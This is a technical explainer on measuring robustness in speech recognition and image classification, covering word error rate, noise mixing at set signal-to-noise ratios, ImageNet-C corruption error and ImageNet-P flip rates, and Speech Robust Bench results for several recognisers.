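# Robustness metrics for speech recognition: error under corruption and consistency under perturbation

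## Accuracy and stability as two separate questions

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, turn recorded speech into text. Much of the audio they receive is poor because of traffic noise, echo or a distant microphone. Robustness is how well a recogniser keeps working on such audio. Researchers measure it in two ways, and a recogniser may do well on one measure and badly on the other. To measure accuracy under bad conditions, they degrade the audio and count the words the recogniser gets wrong. To measure stability, they randomly disturb the same recording several times and compare the outputs with one another.

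A speech recognizer takes in a waveform, a long series of numbers that trace the sound at the microphone, and outputs a string of words. The difficulty of the task depends a good deal on the recording. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists rough word error rates for the best systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech (a collection of audiobook readings), 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

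### Scoring a transcript

To compute figures like these, a tester needs a reference transcript, a human-checked text of what the speaker said. The transcriber has to decide whether to write down every "uh", and whether to write "wanna" or "want to", "three thirty" or "3:30". Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that the answer depends on what the text is for. Testers therefore standardise the reference and the recogniser's output before comparing them. In *Speech Robust Bench*, a test suite for recognisers on degraded audio, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) remove punctuation and convert everything to lower case.

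The standard score is the word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), $D$ the number of deletions (a word missing from the output), $I$ the number of insertions (a word that nobody said), and $N$ the number of words in the reference. The numerator is the edit distance, the smallest number of these edits needed to turn the reference into the output.

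A program finds that minimum by building it up from shorter pieces. Write $d(i,j)$ for the edit distance between the first $i$ words of the reference and the first $j$ words of the output. If either piece is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise

$$d(i,j) = \min\{\, d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[r_i \neq h_j] \,\}$$

where the bracket is 0 if reference word $r_i$ and output word $h_j$ are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The value for the two complete texts is the edit distance.

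Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a real telephone call. The reference is *i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night*, and the recogniser wrote *i got it to the fullest i love to portable form of stores last night*. It inserted *got*, *it* and *form*, left out the first *phone*, and made six substitutions: *to* for *um*, *fullest* for *is*, *love* for *left*, *to* for the second *the*, *of* for the second *phone*, and *stores* for *upstairs*. That makes ten errors over thirteen reference words, or 76.9%. Some testers remove fillers such as *um* before scoring, which would raise the error rate on this sentence to 83.3%, because there would still be ten errors but only twelve reference words.

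The minimum number of edits is fixed, but more than one alignment may reach it. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives the example of *some things are worth noting*, which a recogniser transcribes as *something worth nothing period*. Eleven alignments reach the minimum of five edits. In some of them *worth* matches *worth*, and in others it counts as an error. The WER is the same whichever alignment the program picks, but statements about which words a recogniser got wrong, or how many of its errors were deletions, depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

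WER has no upper limit, because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. An empty output scores exactly 100%, since every reference word counts as a deletion. If the speaker says *yes* and the recogniser writes *yes it is*, two insertions over one reference word give a WER of 200%. Shah and colleagues tested a recogniser called Canary on accented Spanish and found a WER 205 percentage points higher than on clean Spanish speech. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed the number of reference words, so Canary must have inserted more words than the speakers said. Aksënova and colleagues mention one way this can happen, which is that some recognisers produce repetitive nonsense on kinds of audio that were not in their training data.

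Another limitation is that every word counts equally. Jurafsky and Martin would like an error on *Tuesday* to count for more than one on *of*, and say most researchers agree, but nobody has found a weighting that suits every use.

A test set contains hundreds or thousands of utterances. Researchers usually pool them by dividing the total number of edits by the total length of the references.

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{ED}(h_k, r_k)}{\sum_k |r_k|}$$

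$\mathrm{ED}$ is the edit distance, $h_k$ is the output for utterance $k$, and $|r_k|$ is the number of words in its reference. Pooled WER gives long utterances more weight. If a recogniser gets a one-word command wrong and a nine-word sentence right, the pooled WER is 10%, while the average of the two utterances' scores is 50%.

Pooling also hides how much errors vary between utterances. Given two recognisers with the same WER, Aksënova and colleagues would almost always choose the one with the lower standard deviation across utterances, because its worst cases are more predictable. They also recommend reporting high percentiles. *Back to Basics* (2026) gives a reason to do this for degraded audio. As distortion grew, the pooled WER rose only gradually, but errors varied much more between utterances, and the 90th percentile rose faster than the mean.

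That spread is across different sentences. Results for a single sentence can also vary if the noise on it changes, and the way testers add noise explains how.

### Adding noise at a chosen strength

The strength of noise is always relative to the speech. Its measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

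Each 10 dB increase in signal-to-noise ratio multiplies the power of the speech relative to the noise by ten. At 30 dB the speech has a thousand times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times, and at 0 dB the two are equal, so a lower value means noisier audio. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* used speech over a recording of a busy café, at +20 dB for the easy condition, +10 dB for the medium and +4 dB for the hard. The researchers took +4 dB from earlier work on older adults with hearing loss, where it was the typical level of the situations those people found noisy. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio (audio)*, an online demonstration, has examples from 40 dB down to −10 dB.

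To reach a chosen SNR, software scales the noise and adds it to the speech. With PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, the function that Shah and colleagues use, the result for a speech waveform $x$ and a noise waveform $n$ is

$$y = x + a\,n, \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\lVert n \rVert^2} \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10}}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared values of the waveform, its total energy. If speech and noise start out with equal energy and the tester wants 20 dB, then $a$ is 0.1. Shah and colleagues' table of severity levels, the fixed strengths at which they apply each alteration, has noise at 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB (their main text gives a range of 40 to 10 dB for environmental noise). Mixing of this kind is cheap and exact, though not quite lifelike. People change how they speak when it is loud around them, the Lombard effect, and Aksënova and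 colleagues note that noise added afterwards leaves this out.

The SNR sets the noise level over the whole utterance, but not where in the utterance the noise falls. Shah and colleagues pick a random recording of environmental noise for each utterance, and for white noise they draw fresh random numbers. Two draws at 10 dB can therefore sound quite different. For example, a door may slam over the verb in one and during a pause in the other. If the recogniser's output changes between the two draws, the cause is the particular noise and not its strength.

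### Two definitions of robustness

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures accuracy and stability separately for image classifiers, which assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It introduces two sets of altered photographs, ImageNet-C to measure accuracy and ImageNet-P to measure stability.

Let $f$ be the classifier and let $(x, y)$ be an image with its true label, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Let $C$ be a collection of corruptions, such as fog or blur, each with a probability that roughly matches how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is then

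$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\, \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big( f(c(x)) = y \big) \big]$$

In words: draw a corruption, apply it to an image, and see whether the classifier gives the true label. The score is the probability that it does, averaged over corruptions. For perturbation robustness, let $\mathcal{E}$ be a collection of small changes, such as a slight tilt or a shift by one pixel:

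$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\, \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big( f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x) \big) \big]$$

Here the score is the probability that the classifier gives the altered image the same label as the original.

The formulas for corruption robustness and perturbation robustness look alike, but only the first uses the correct label. In the second, the label $y$ is drawn with the image but never used. A classifier that mistakes a toucan for a pelican, and keeps doing so as the image tilts, is therefore perfectly stable on that image. If the tilt led it to the right answer, its stability would fall. Because stability doesn't depend on labels, testers can also measure it on unlabelled images.

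Corruption robustness and perturbation robustness are both averages over changes chosen without regard to the classifier, whereas adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most damaging small change an attacker could tailor to that classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared several classifiers and concluded that corruption and perturbation robustness "track distinct concepts".

Speech researchers use these terms more loosely. Shah and colleagues call any alteration of the audio a perturbation, even one that leaves the words barely audible. The narrower use is worth keeping, with "corruption" for when a tester scores the output against the reference and "perturbation" for when a tester checks whether the output changes. The same café noise can be either, depending on which comparison the tester makes.

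The formulas have to be adapted for speech recognisers because $f(c(x)) = y$ is all or nothing, while a transcript can be right apart from one word. The literal counterpart is the sentence error rate, the share of sentences with at least one error, which testers sometimes report. But it counts a forty-word sentence with one error the same as a completely wrong transcript. WER is the standard partly because it distinguishes between the two.

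### Three recognisers with the same error rate

A mean WER can give an incomplete picture of how a recogniser behaves, as an invented example shows. Someone says *turn the heating off at nine*, and a tester makes three noisy versions of the recording, each with a different random draw of noise at the same SNR. Three recognisers, P, Q and R, each transcribe all three versions.

| Noise draw | P | Q | R |
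|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn the **eating** off at nine | turn the **eating** off at nine | turn the heating off at nine |
| 2 | turn the heating **of** at nine | turn the **eating** off at nine | turn the heating off at nine |
| 3 | turn the heating off at **night** | turn the **eating** off at nine | turn the **eating of** at **night** |
| WER on each draw | 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% | 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% | 0%, 0%, 50% |
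| Mean WER | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The reference has six words, so one substitution gives a WER of 16.7% and three give 50%. Each recogniser makes three errors over eighteen reference words, so all three have a mean WER of 16.7%. Pooling the draws gives the same figure as averaging them because the reference is the same every time.

A user would still notice a difference. P gets a different word wrong each time. Q always outputs *eating*, whatever the noise. R transcribes the command correctly twice and then outputs *turn the eating of at night*. Which is the most robust?

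## How image classifiers are tested: ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

P, Q and R are equally accurate, and Q is the most stable because its output never changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P from ImageNet's validation photographs, each of which has one correct label out of 1,000 classes.

### Corruption error

ImageNet-C has fifteen types of corruption in four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise (such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light), shot noise and impulse noise. The blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group has contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and an elastic transformation that stretches or squeezes small patches of the photograph. Each type has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the software also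 varies the corruption between photographs, for example by giving each one different fog.

The tester first runs the classifier on the unaltered photographs and records its clean error, the percentage of pictures for which its first choice is wrong. The tester then does the same for every corruption $c$ at every severity $s$, which gives the errors $E_{s,c}$. The Corruption Error of a classifier $f$ is its total over the five severities divided by the total for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

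$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how hard each corruption is. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet gets 92.3% of pictures wrong under impulse noise but 56.5% under brightness changes, so a 60% error rate would be good for impulse noise and poor for brightness. The mean of the fifteen Corruption Errors is the mean corruption error (mCE). Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

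ResNet-50, a 2015 network much deeper than AlexNet, has a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Under Gaussian noise, its error averages about 71% and AlexNet's 88.6%, which gives a Corruption Error of 80. For brightness, the errors are about 32% and 56.5%, which gives 57. The mean Corruption Error over all fifteen corruptions is 76.7, so ResNet-50 makes roughly three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet on corrupted images, but only 55% as many on clean ones.

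Averaging over many corruptions also reveals when a remedy for one makes a classifier worse on others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich denoised the images before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the denoising slightly blurred images without noise, which outweighed the gains on noisy ones.

### Why the relative score looks worse

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is good at recognising pictures in general. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error at every severity, for the classifier and for AlexNet:

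$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%. AlexNet's rises by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50's Relative Corruption Error is therefore 104, even though it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet. Its mean over the fifteen corruptions, the relative mCE, is 105.0. Five other networks newer than AlexNet also scored above 100, from 103.9 for ResNet-18 to 123.3 for VGG-11. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better general accuracy explained most of the fall in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

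A relative mCE near 100 is compatible with real progress, because the metric counts lost accuracy in percentage points. Averaged over all the corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls about 35 points, from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's falls a similar 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%. But ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet keeps only 37%. AlexNet also had less accuracy to lose, and its 92.3% error on impulse noise could hardly get much higher.

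The relative score is also sensitive to corruptions that AlexNet handles well, because the score is divided by AlexNet's increase in error, which is small for those corruptions. JPEG compression, for example, raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points. SqueezeNet, a deliberately small network, has a Relative Corruption Error of 229 on JPEG compression, which raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 117.9.

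Some later designs improved on both scores. DenseNet-121's clean error (25.6%) is slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) are lower, so better accuracy on clean images can't explain the gain.

### Flip rate

ImageNet-P turns each photograph into short sequences of more than thirty frames, one for each of ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. The changes are much milder than in ImageNet-C. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time. The tester counts how often the classifier's first choice changes from one frame to the next. Let there be $K$ sequences of $T$ frames each, and let $\ell_{k,t}$ be the label that the classifier gives to frame $t$ of sequence $k$. The flip probability for perturbation $p$ is then

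$$\mathrm{FP}_p = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=2}^{T} [\,\ell_{k,t} \neq \ell_{k,t-1}\,]}{K\,(T-1)}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they are the same.

The two noise perturbations need a different comparison. Their first frame is the clean photograph, and every later frame is that same photograph with a little fresh noise, so neighbouring frames have no natural order. Here the tester compares each frame with the clean one:

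$$\mathrm{FP}_p = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=2}^{T} [\,\ell_{k,t} \neq \ell_{k,1}\,]}{K\,(T-1)}$$

The result can depend heavily on whether each frame is compared with the previous frame or with the first. Suppose a classifier labels five frames *toucan, pelican, pelican, pelican, pelican*. Comparing neighbours gives one flip out of four, or 25%, while comparing with the first frame gives 100%. If the labels are instead *toucan, pelican, toucan, pelican, toucan*, comparing neighbours gives 100% and comparing with the first frame gives 50%.

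A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's for the same perturbation, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbations. The division matters more here than in ImageNet-C because AlexNet's flip probability ranges from 4.9% for brightness to 30.1% for shot noise. Even before division, flip probabilities were high for such small changes. ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as the scale of the picture changed, or almost five times in a sequence of 31 frames.

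Some applications show the user the classifier's five best guesses, and their order can change even when the first guess stays the same. The top-5 distance measures this by adding up how many places each of the five guesses has moved, counting any place below fifth as sixth. The distance is 2 if the first two guesses swap, 12 if the whole list reverses, and 1 if only the fifth guess drops off the list, however far it falls. The tester averages the distance over the frames, divides by AlexNet's figure and averages over the perturbations to get the mean top-5 distance (mT5D).

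Hendrycks and Dietterich define no relative flip rate because they found no natural formula for one. The relative mCE subtracts a classifier's errors on clean pictures. An ordinary classifier gives identical frames the same label, so flips occur only between different pictures and there is no baseline flip rate to subtract.

They also decided against using the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels, though these would show changes too small to alter the label. Classifiers differ in calibration, which is how well their probabilities match how often they are right. If an overconfident classifier drops from 99% to 90% and a cautious one from 60% to 50%, it is hard to tell which has changed more.

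### Evidence that the two scores differ

The claim that corruption and perturbation robustness "track distinct concepts" stands beside a chart of mean top-5 distances. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that the VGG networks are worse than the ResNets on corrupted pictures but can be just as stable or more so. They add that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's internal values, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions and less robust to perturbations. Their results for eleven networks allow a closer look (lower is better in every column):

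| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate | Mean top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
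| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 | 76.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 | 74.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

The example of batch normalisation holds only for the top-5 distance, which rises from 78.6 to 80.5, while the flip rate falls slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 are a better example, because VGG-19 has the worse mCE but is more stable on both measures. Such cases are rare. The eleven networks make 55 pairs, and ranking by mCE gives the same order as ranking by mean flip rate for 54 of them, and the same order as ranking by top-5 distance for 52. On this evidence, the two kinds of robustness are closely related in practice despite their different definitions, at least across network designs.

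The difference between corruption error and stability is clearer when a network's training or design changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried stability training, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for a clean picture and a noisy copy. The mCE got worse at every setting, while the flip rate of the best version improved slightly, from 58% to 57%. Two designs that process the picture at several scales at once lowered the mCE by about three points, with no noticeable gain in stability.

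The clearest separation comes from *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022), which compared ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. The paper reports plain accuracy on ImageNet-C, so higher is better in the first two columns below and lower is better in the third.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
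| Adversarial training | 63.9 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 41.0 | 58.6 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 74.9 | 45.2 | 54.4 |
| AutoAugment | 77.6 | 45.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 46.2 | 56.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 37.6 |
| NoisyMix | 77.6 | 52.3 | 28.5 |

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it, lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by seven points and cut the flip rate by more than two fifths. Like recogniser Q, the resulting network is often wrong but consistently so. Erichson and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to adversarial training helping with fine-grained changes but hurting with broad ones such as fog. This difference doesn't explain the low flip rate, because the rate is just as low (33.4) when they leave out the noise sequences.

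Mixup and AugMix, two ways of altering the training pictures, also differ more in stability than in accuracy. Their accuracies on ImageNet-C are only two points apart, but Mixup barely changes the flip rate, while AugMix cuts it by a third. AugMix penalises the network during training when its outputs for different versions of a picture disagree, as does NoisyMix, which has the lowest flip rate of all. Networks seem to become stable mainly when their training rewards stability, and to gain little stability from higher accuracy alone.

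Larger networks and more training data tended to lower both the mean corruption error (mCE) and the mean flip rate. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks trained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels. For the same architecture, the extra data lowered the mCE from 66.6 to 51.7 and the mean flip rate from 46.1 to 38.8. The largest network reached 45.7 and 27.8. Its relative mCE, a less flattering score, was 61.8, which was still much better than AlexNet's.

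Shortly afterwards, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, reduced the mCE to 28.3 and the mean flip rate to 12.2. In their method, one network labels 300 million unlabelled pictures, and another of equal or larger size learns to reproduce those labels from altered copies. This training also rewards consistency, though Xie and colleagues had not set out to improve robustness. Part of the gain came from larger images; at the standard size, the scores were 30.0 and 14.2.

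### AlexNet as the divisor

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even an imaginary one with 100% error on everything, which would make the mCE a plain average of the error rates. The choice hardly matters for ResNet-50, whose plain average error is 77% of AlexNet's and whose mCE is 76.7.

Dividing by the baseline's scores gives the corruptions different weights. One percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE by 0.12, while one point on impulse noise changes it by 0.07. The weights differ more in the mean flip rate, where a point of flip probability on brightness counts about six times as much as a point on shot noise. A different baseline network could therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers of similar quality.

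Dividing by AlexNet's error also affects which corruption ranks worst. ResNet-50 has its highest error rate, about 77%, under impulse noise, but its highest Corruption Error is for frosted glass blur, where its error rate is about 74%. The order changes because AlexNet's error was lower under glass blur than under impulse noise.

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, test models that predict readings such as air quality from faulty sensors. They instead divide each model's error under a fault by that model's own error on clean data. This divisor is the same for every fault, so the fault with a model's highest score is always the one with its highest error. But an inaccurate model can look robust. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecaster, had the second-lowest degradation on two datasets where its clean predictions were no better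 than repeating the last reading. Windmann and colleagues therefore also report clean error and error under faults.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error alongside the mCE. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) does not divide by AlexNet's errors, on the grounds that AlexNet has a fixed number of layers and would be a misleading baseline for networks whose depth adapts to the input. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because AlexNet's errors are the same for every classifier tested and can skew a comparison only through the weight they give each corruption.

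### When the training data resembles the test

Both benchmarks are meant to test how classifiers handle changes absent from their training data. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their work, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages such training and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. It allows training with other distortions and with ordinary cropping, even though cropping overlaps with the translation sequences of ImageNet-P.

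Leaving the exact test corruptions out of the training data may not be enough, according to Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. In one experiment, they trained networks with augmentations (altered copies of pictures added to the training data) made by laying shifted copies of a picture over one another. The result looks much like motion blur, and the networks did much better on motion blur even though they hadn't been trained on it. Changes of colour gave no such benefit.

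They then tested 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations on small pictures. For each combination, they measured how close its nearest sample came to each test corruption in a neural network's internal representation. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance correlated strongly with fewer errors (a rank correlation above 0.6).

To see how results would change without this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues made thirty new corruptions and chose the ten least like those of ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that both sets were about equally hard for a network with ordinary training, which had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on the new set. The error of Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to training pictures, rose from 49.3% to 56.6%, and its lead over ordinary training shrank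 from almost nine points to about one. AugMix, which had nearly the same error as Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C, rose less, from 49.2% to 52.4%. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new set.

This is strong evidence that some published gains on ImageNet-C, though not all, came from augmentations that resembled the test corruptions. AugMix still beat ordinary training by five points on the unfamiliar corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues take as a sign that general robustness is achievable. They recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), but Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the main fifteen for this purpose.

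Some developers openly address the overlap between their training augmentations and the test corruptions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their augmentations include brightness and contrast, and that this may have helped their scores. Erichson and colleagues, whose method trains on white noise, also report results without the noise corruptions. Excluding these corruptions reduces their lead over standard training on ImageNet-C from 13 points to 10.

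Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training data collected from the web already contains blurred pictures and JPEG artefacts, so an overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions is hard to rule out. Recent models score so well on ImageNet-C that there is little room left to improve, and it is unclear whether they have learned to generalise or have seen the distortions before. Li and colleagues replaced the corruptions with six artificial ones that should be rare even on the web. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on these, which suggests that familiarity does not account for all of the progress.

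### Conditions for using the scores

The two benchmarks work as they do because of five conditions, which a tester has to check before using the same formulas on anything other than labelled pictures:

1. Each input has one label. An answer is then either right or wrong, and two answers are either the same or different.
2. Error can't exceed 100%. This limits how much any one corruption can add to the mean. On impulse noise no classifier can have a Corruption Error above 108, because AlexNet's error is already 92.3%.
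3. Everyone divides by the same baseline figures, and these have to come from the same image files. ImageNet-C stores its pictures with light JPEG compression, and Mintun and colleagues warn that applying the corruptions directly in memory can change the results. Speech testers have to find their own estimate of how hard each corruption is.
4. The training data contains neither the test corruptions nor close imitations of them. Otherwise a low mCE may reflect familiarity.
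5. The frames have an order, so that comparing neighbours makes sense. Where they have none, as with noise, the flip probability falls back on the clean picture. Repeated random draws of noise over a spoken sentence have no order either, so a speech tester can compare every pair of transcripts instead.

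## Word error rate on corrupted speech

Speech researchers were measuring error under noise long before ImageNet-C. In the Aurora framework, which Hirsch and Pearce published in 2000, a tester adds noise to recordings of spoken digits at several fixed signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) and runs the recogniser on each version. Plotting word error rate (WER) against SNR shows the noise level at which the recogniser starts to fail. Shah and colleagues count Aurora as an early attempt at a comprehensive benchmark, but limited to strings of digits, which are much simpler than the long sentences people now expect recognisers to transcribe.

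Curves also show when the better recogniser depends on the noise level. In the first version of Speech Robust Bench, the small recogniser Whisper tiny.en did better than the older DeepSpeech at the milder severity levels and worse at the highest. An average over all levels would hide this. But a tester who also wants to cover echo, music, accents and bad telephone lines ends up with dozens of curves and needs some way to organise them.

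### How the test works

The tester starts with clean recordings and accurate reference transcripts, because any noise or mistakes already there would blur the effect of the corruption. Software then makes a corrupted copy of every recording for each corruption $c$ at each severity level $s$. The recogniser transcribes the clean recordings and all the copies, and the tester scores every output against the same references. This gives one clean WER and one WER for each combination of corruption and severity. The difference between them is the WER degradation (WERD):

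$$\mathrm{WERD}_{c,s} = \mathrm{WER}_{c,s} - \mathrm{WER}_{\text{clean}}$$

If a recogniser gets 4% of words wrong on clean speech and 9% wrong at 10 dB, its WERD at 10 dB is 5 percentage points. WERD uses the same subtraction as ImageNet-C's relative score but does not divide by AlexNet's increase in error. Shah and colleagues also divide WER and WERD by an estimate of each corruption's difficulty to get the normalised scores NWER and NWERD.

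Their first version, from March 2024, had 69 alterations of the audio. The published version of 2025 has 114 scenarios, which fall into several groups:

| Group | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Noise | Random hiss, or recordings of environmental sounds, music or other people talking |
| Rooms | Echo and simulated room acoustics |
| Digital changes | Filters, resampling, and changes of speed, pitch or volume |
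| Synthetic voices | A program reads the transcript aloud in the voice of one of many speakers with various accents |
| Accents | 640 clean recordings of English speakers whose accent is not American |
| Social settings | Meetings and dinner parties, each recorded with a microphone on the speaker and another across the room |
| Adversarial attacks | Noise optimised to make a recogniser fail |

For most groups, the software starts from LibriSpeech audiobooks, TED talks, or audiobooks in other languages. The accent and social-setting groups use real recordings instead. About a quarter of the accented recordings are South Asian and another quarter are British.

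One type of adversarial attack computes separate noise for each recording, using full knowledge of the recogniser. The other computes a single noise signal from a set of practice recordings, such as 500 from LibriSpeech, and adds it to every test recording.

### What a severity level means

Each adjustable corruption has four severity levels, but the strength of these levels changed between versions. For Gaussian noise, which is random hiss, the SNRs are:

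| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | 10 dB | 5 dB | 1 dB | −10 dB |
| Last | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |

The mildest noise in the first version is therefore as strong as level 3 in the last. At −10 dB, the noise has ten times the power of the speech, and no level in the last version has noise nearly that strong. A tester who compares scores from different versions, or reports a score "at severity 2", also needs to give the SNR.

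Severity levels are also not comparable between corruptions. In the first version, speech is played 1.25 times as fast at level 1 and twice as fast at level 4, while echoes arrive after an eighth of a second at level 1 and one second at level 4. Nobody has matched these to the noise levels. For room acoustics, Shah and colleagues ranked 6,000 simulated rooms by how much they degraded the speech. Level 1 contains only the mildest 1% of rooms, and each of the other levels contains about a third. The steps between levels are therefore uneven, with the average SNR falling by about 4 dB from level 1 to level 2 and by 1.3 dB at each later step.

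### Results for recognisers up to 2024

The table below gives LibriSpeech results for six of the recognisers that Shah and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier. The first column of figures shows clean WER in per cent, and the others show the percentage points added by each group of corruptions.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Environmental noise | White noise | Rooms | Special effects | Audio processing | Synthetic voices | Average |
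|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Canary-1B | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| HuBERT large | 2.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
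| MMS-1B | 15.4 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 10.1 |

Shah and colleagues label these columns NWERD, but the figures are almost certainly plain WERD. In the same table, Canary's result for accented Spanish is 205, which they report in the text as its WERD, with an NWERD of 700%.

Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers by WER, but came only fifth in robustness. The table suggests that this is because special effects add 12.7 points to its WER, against 1.6 for Whisper large-v2. Noise hardly affects Canary, so testing it only with added noise would not have revealed this weakness.

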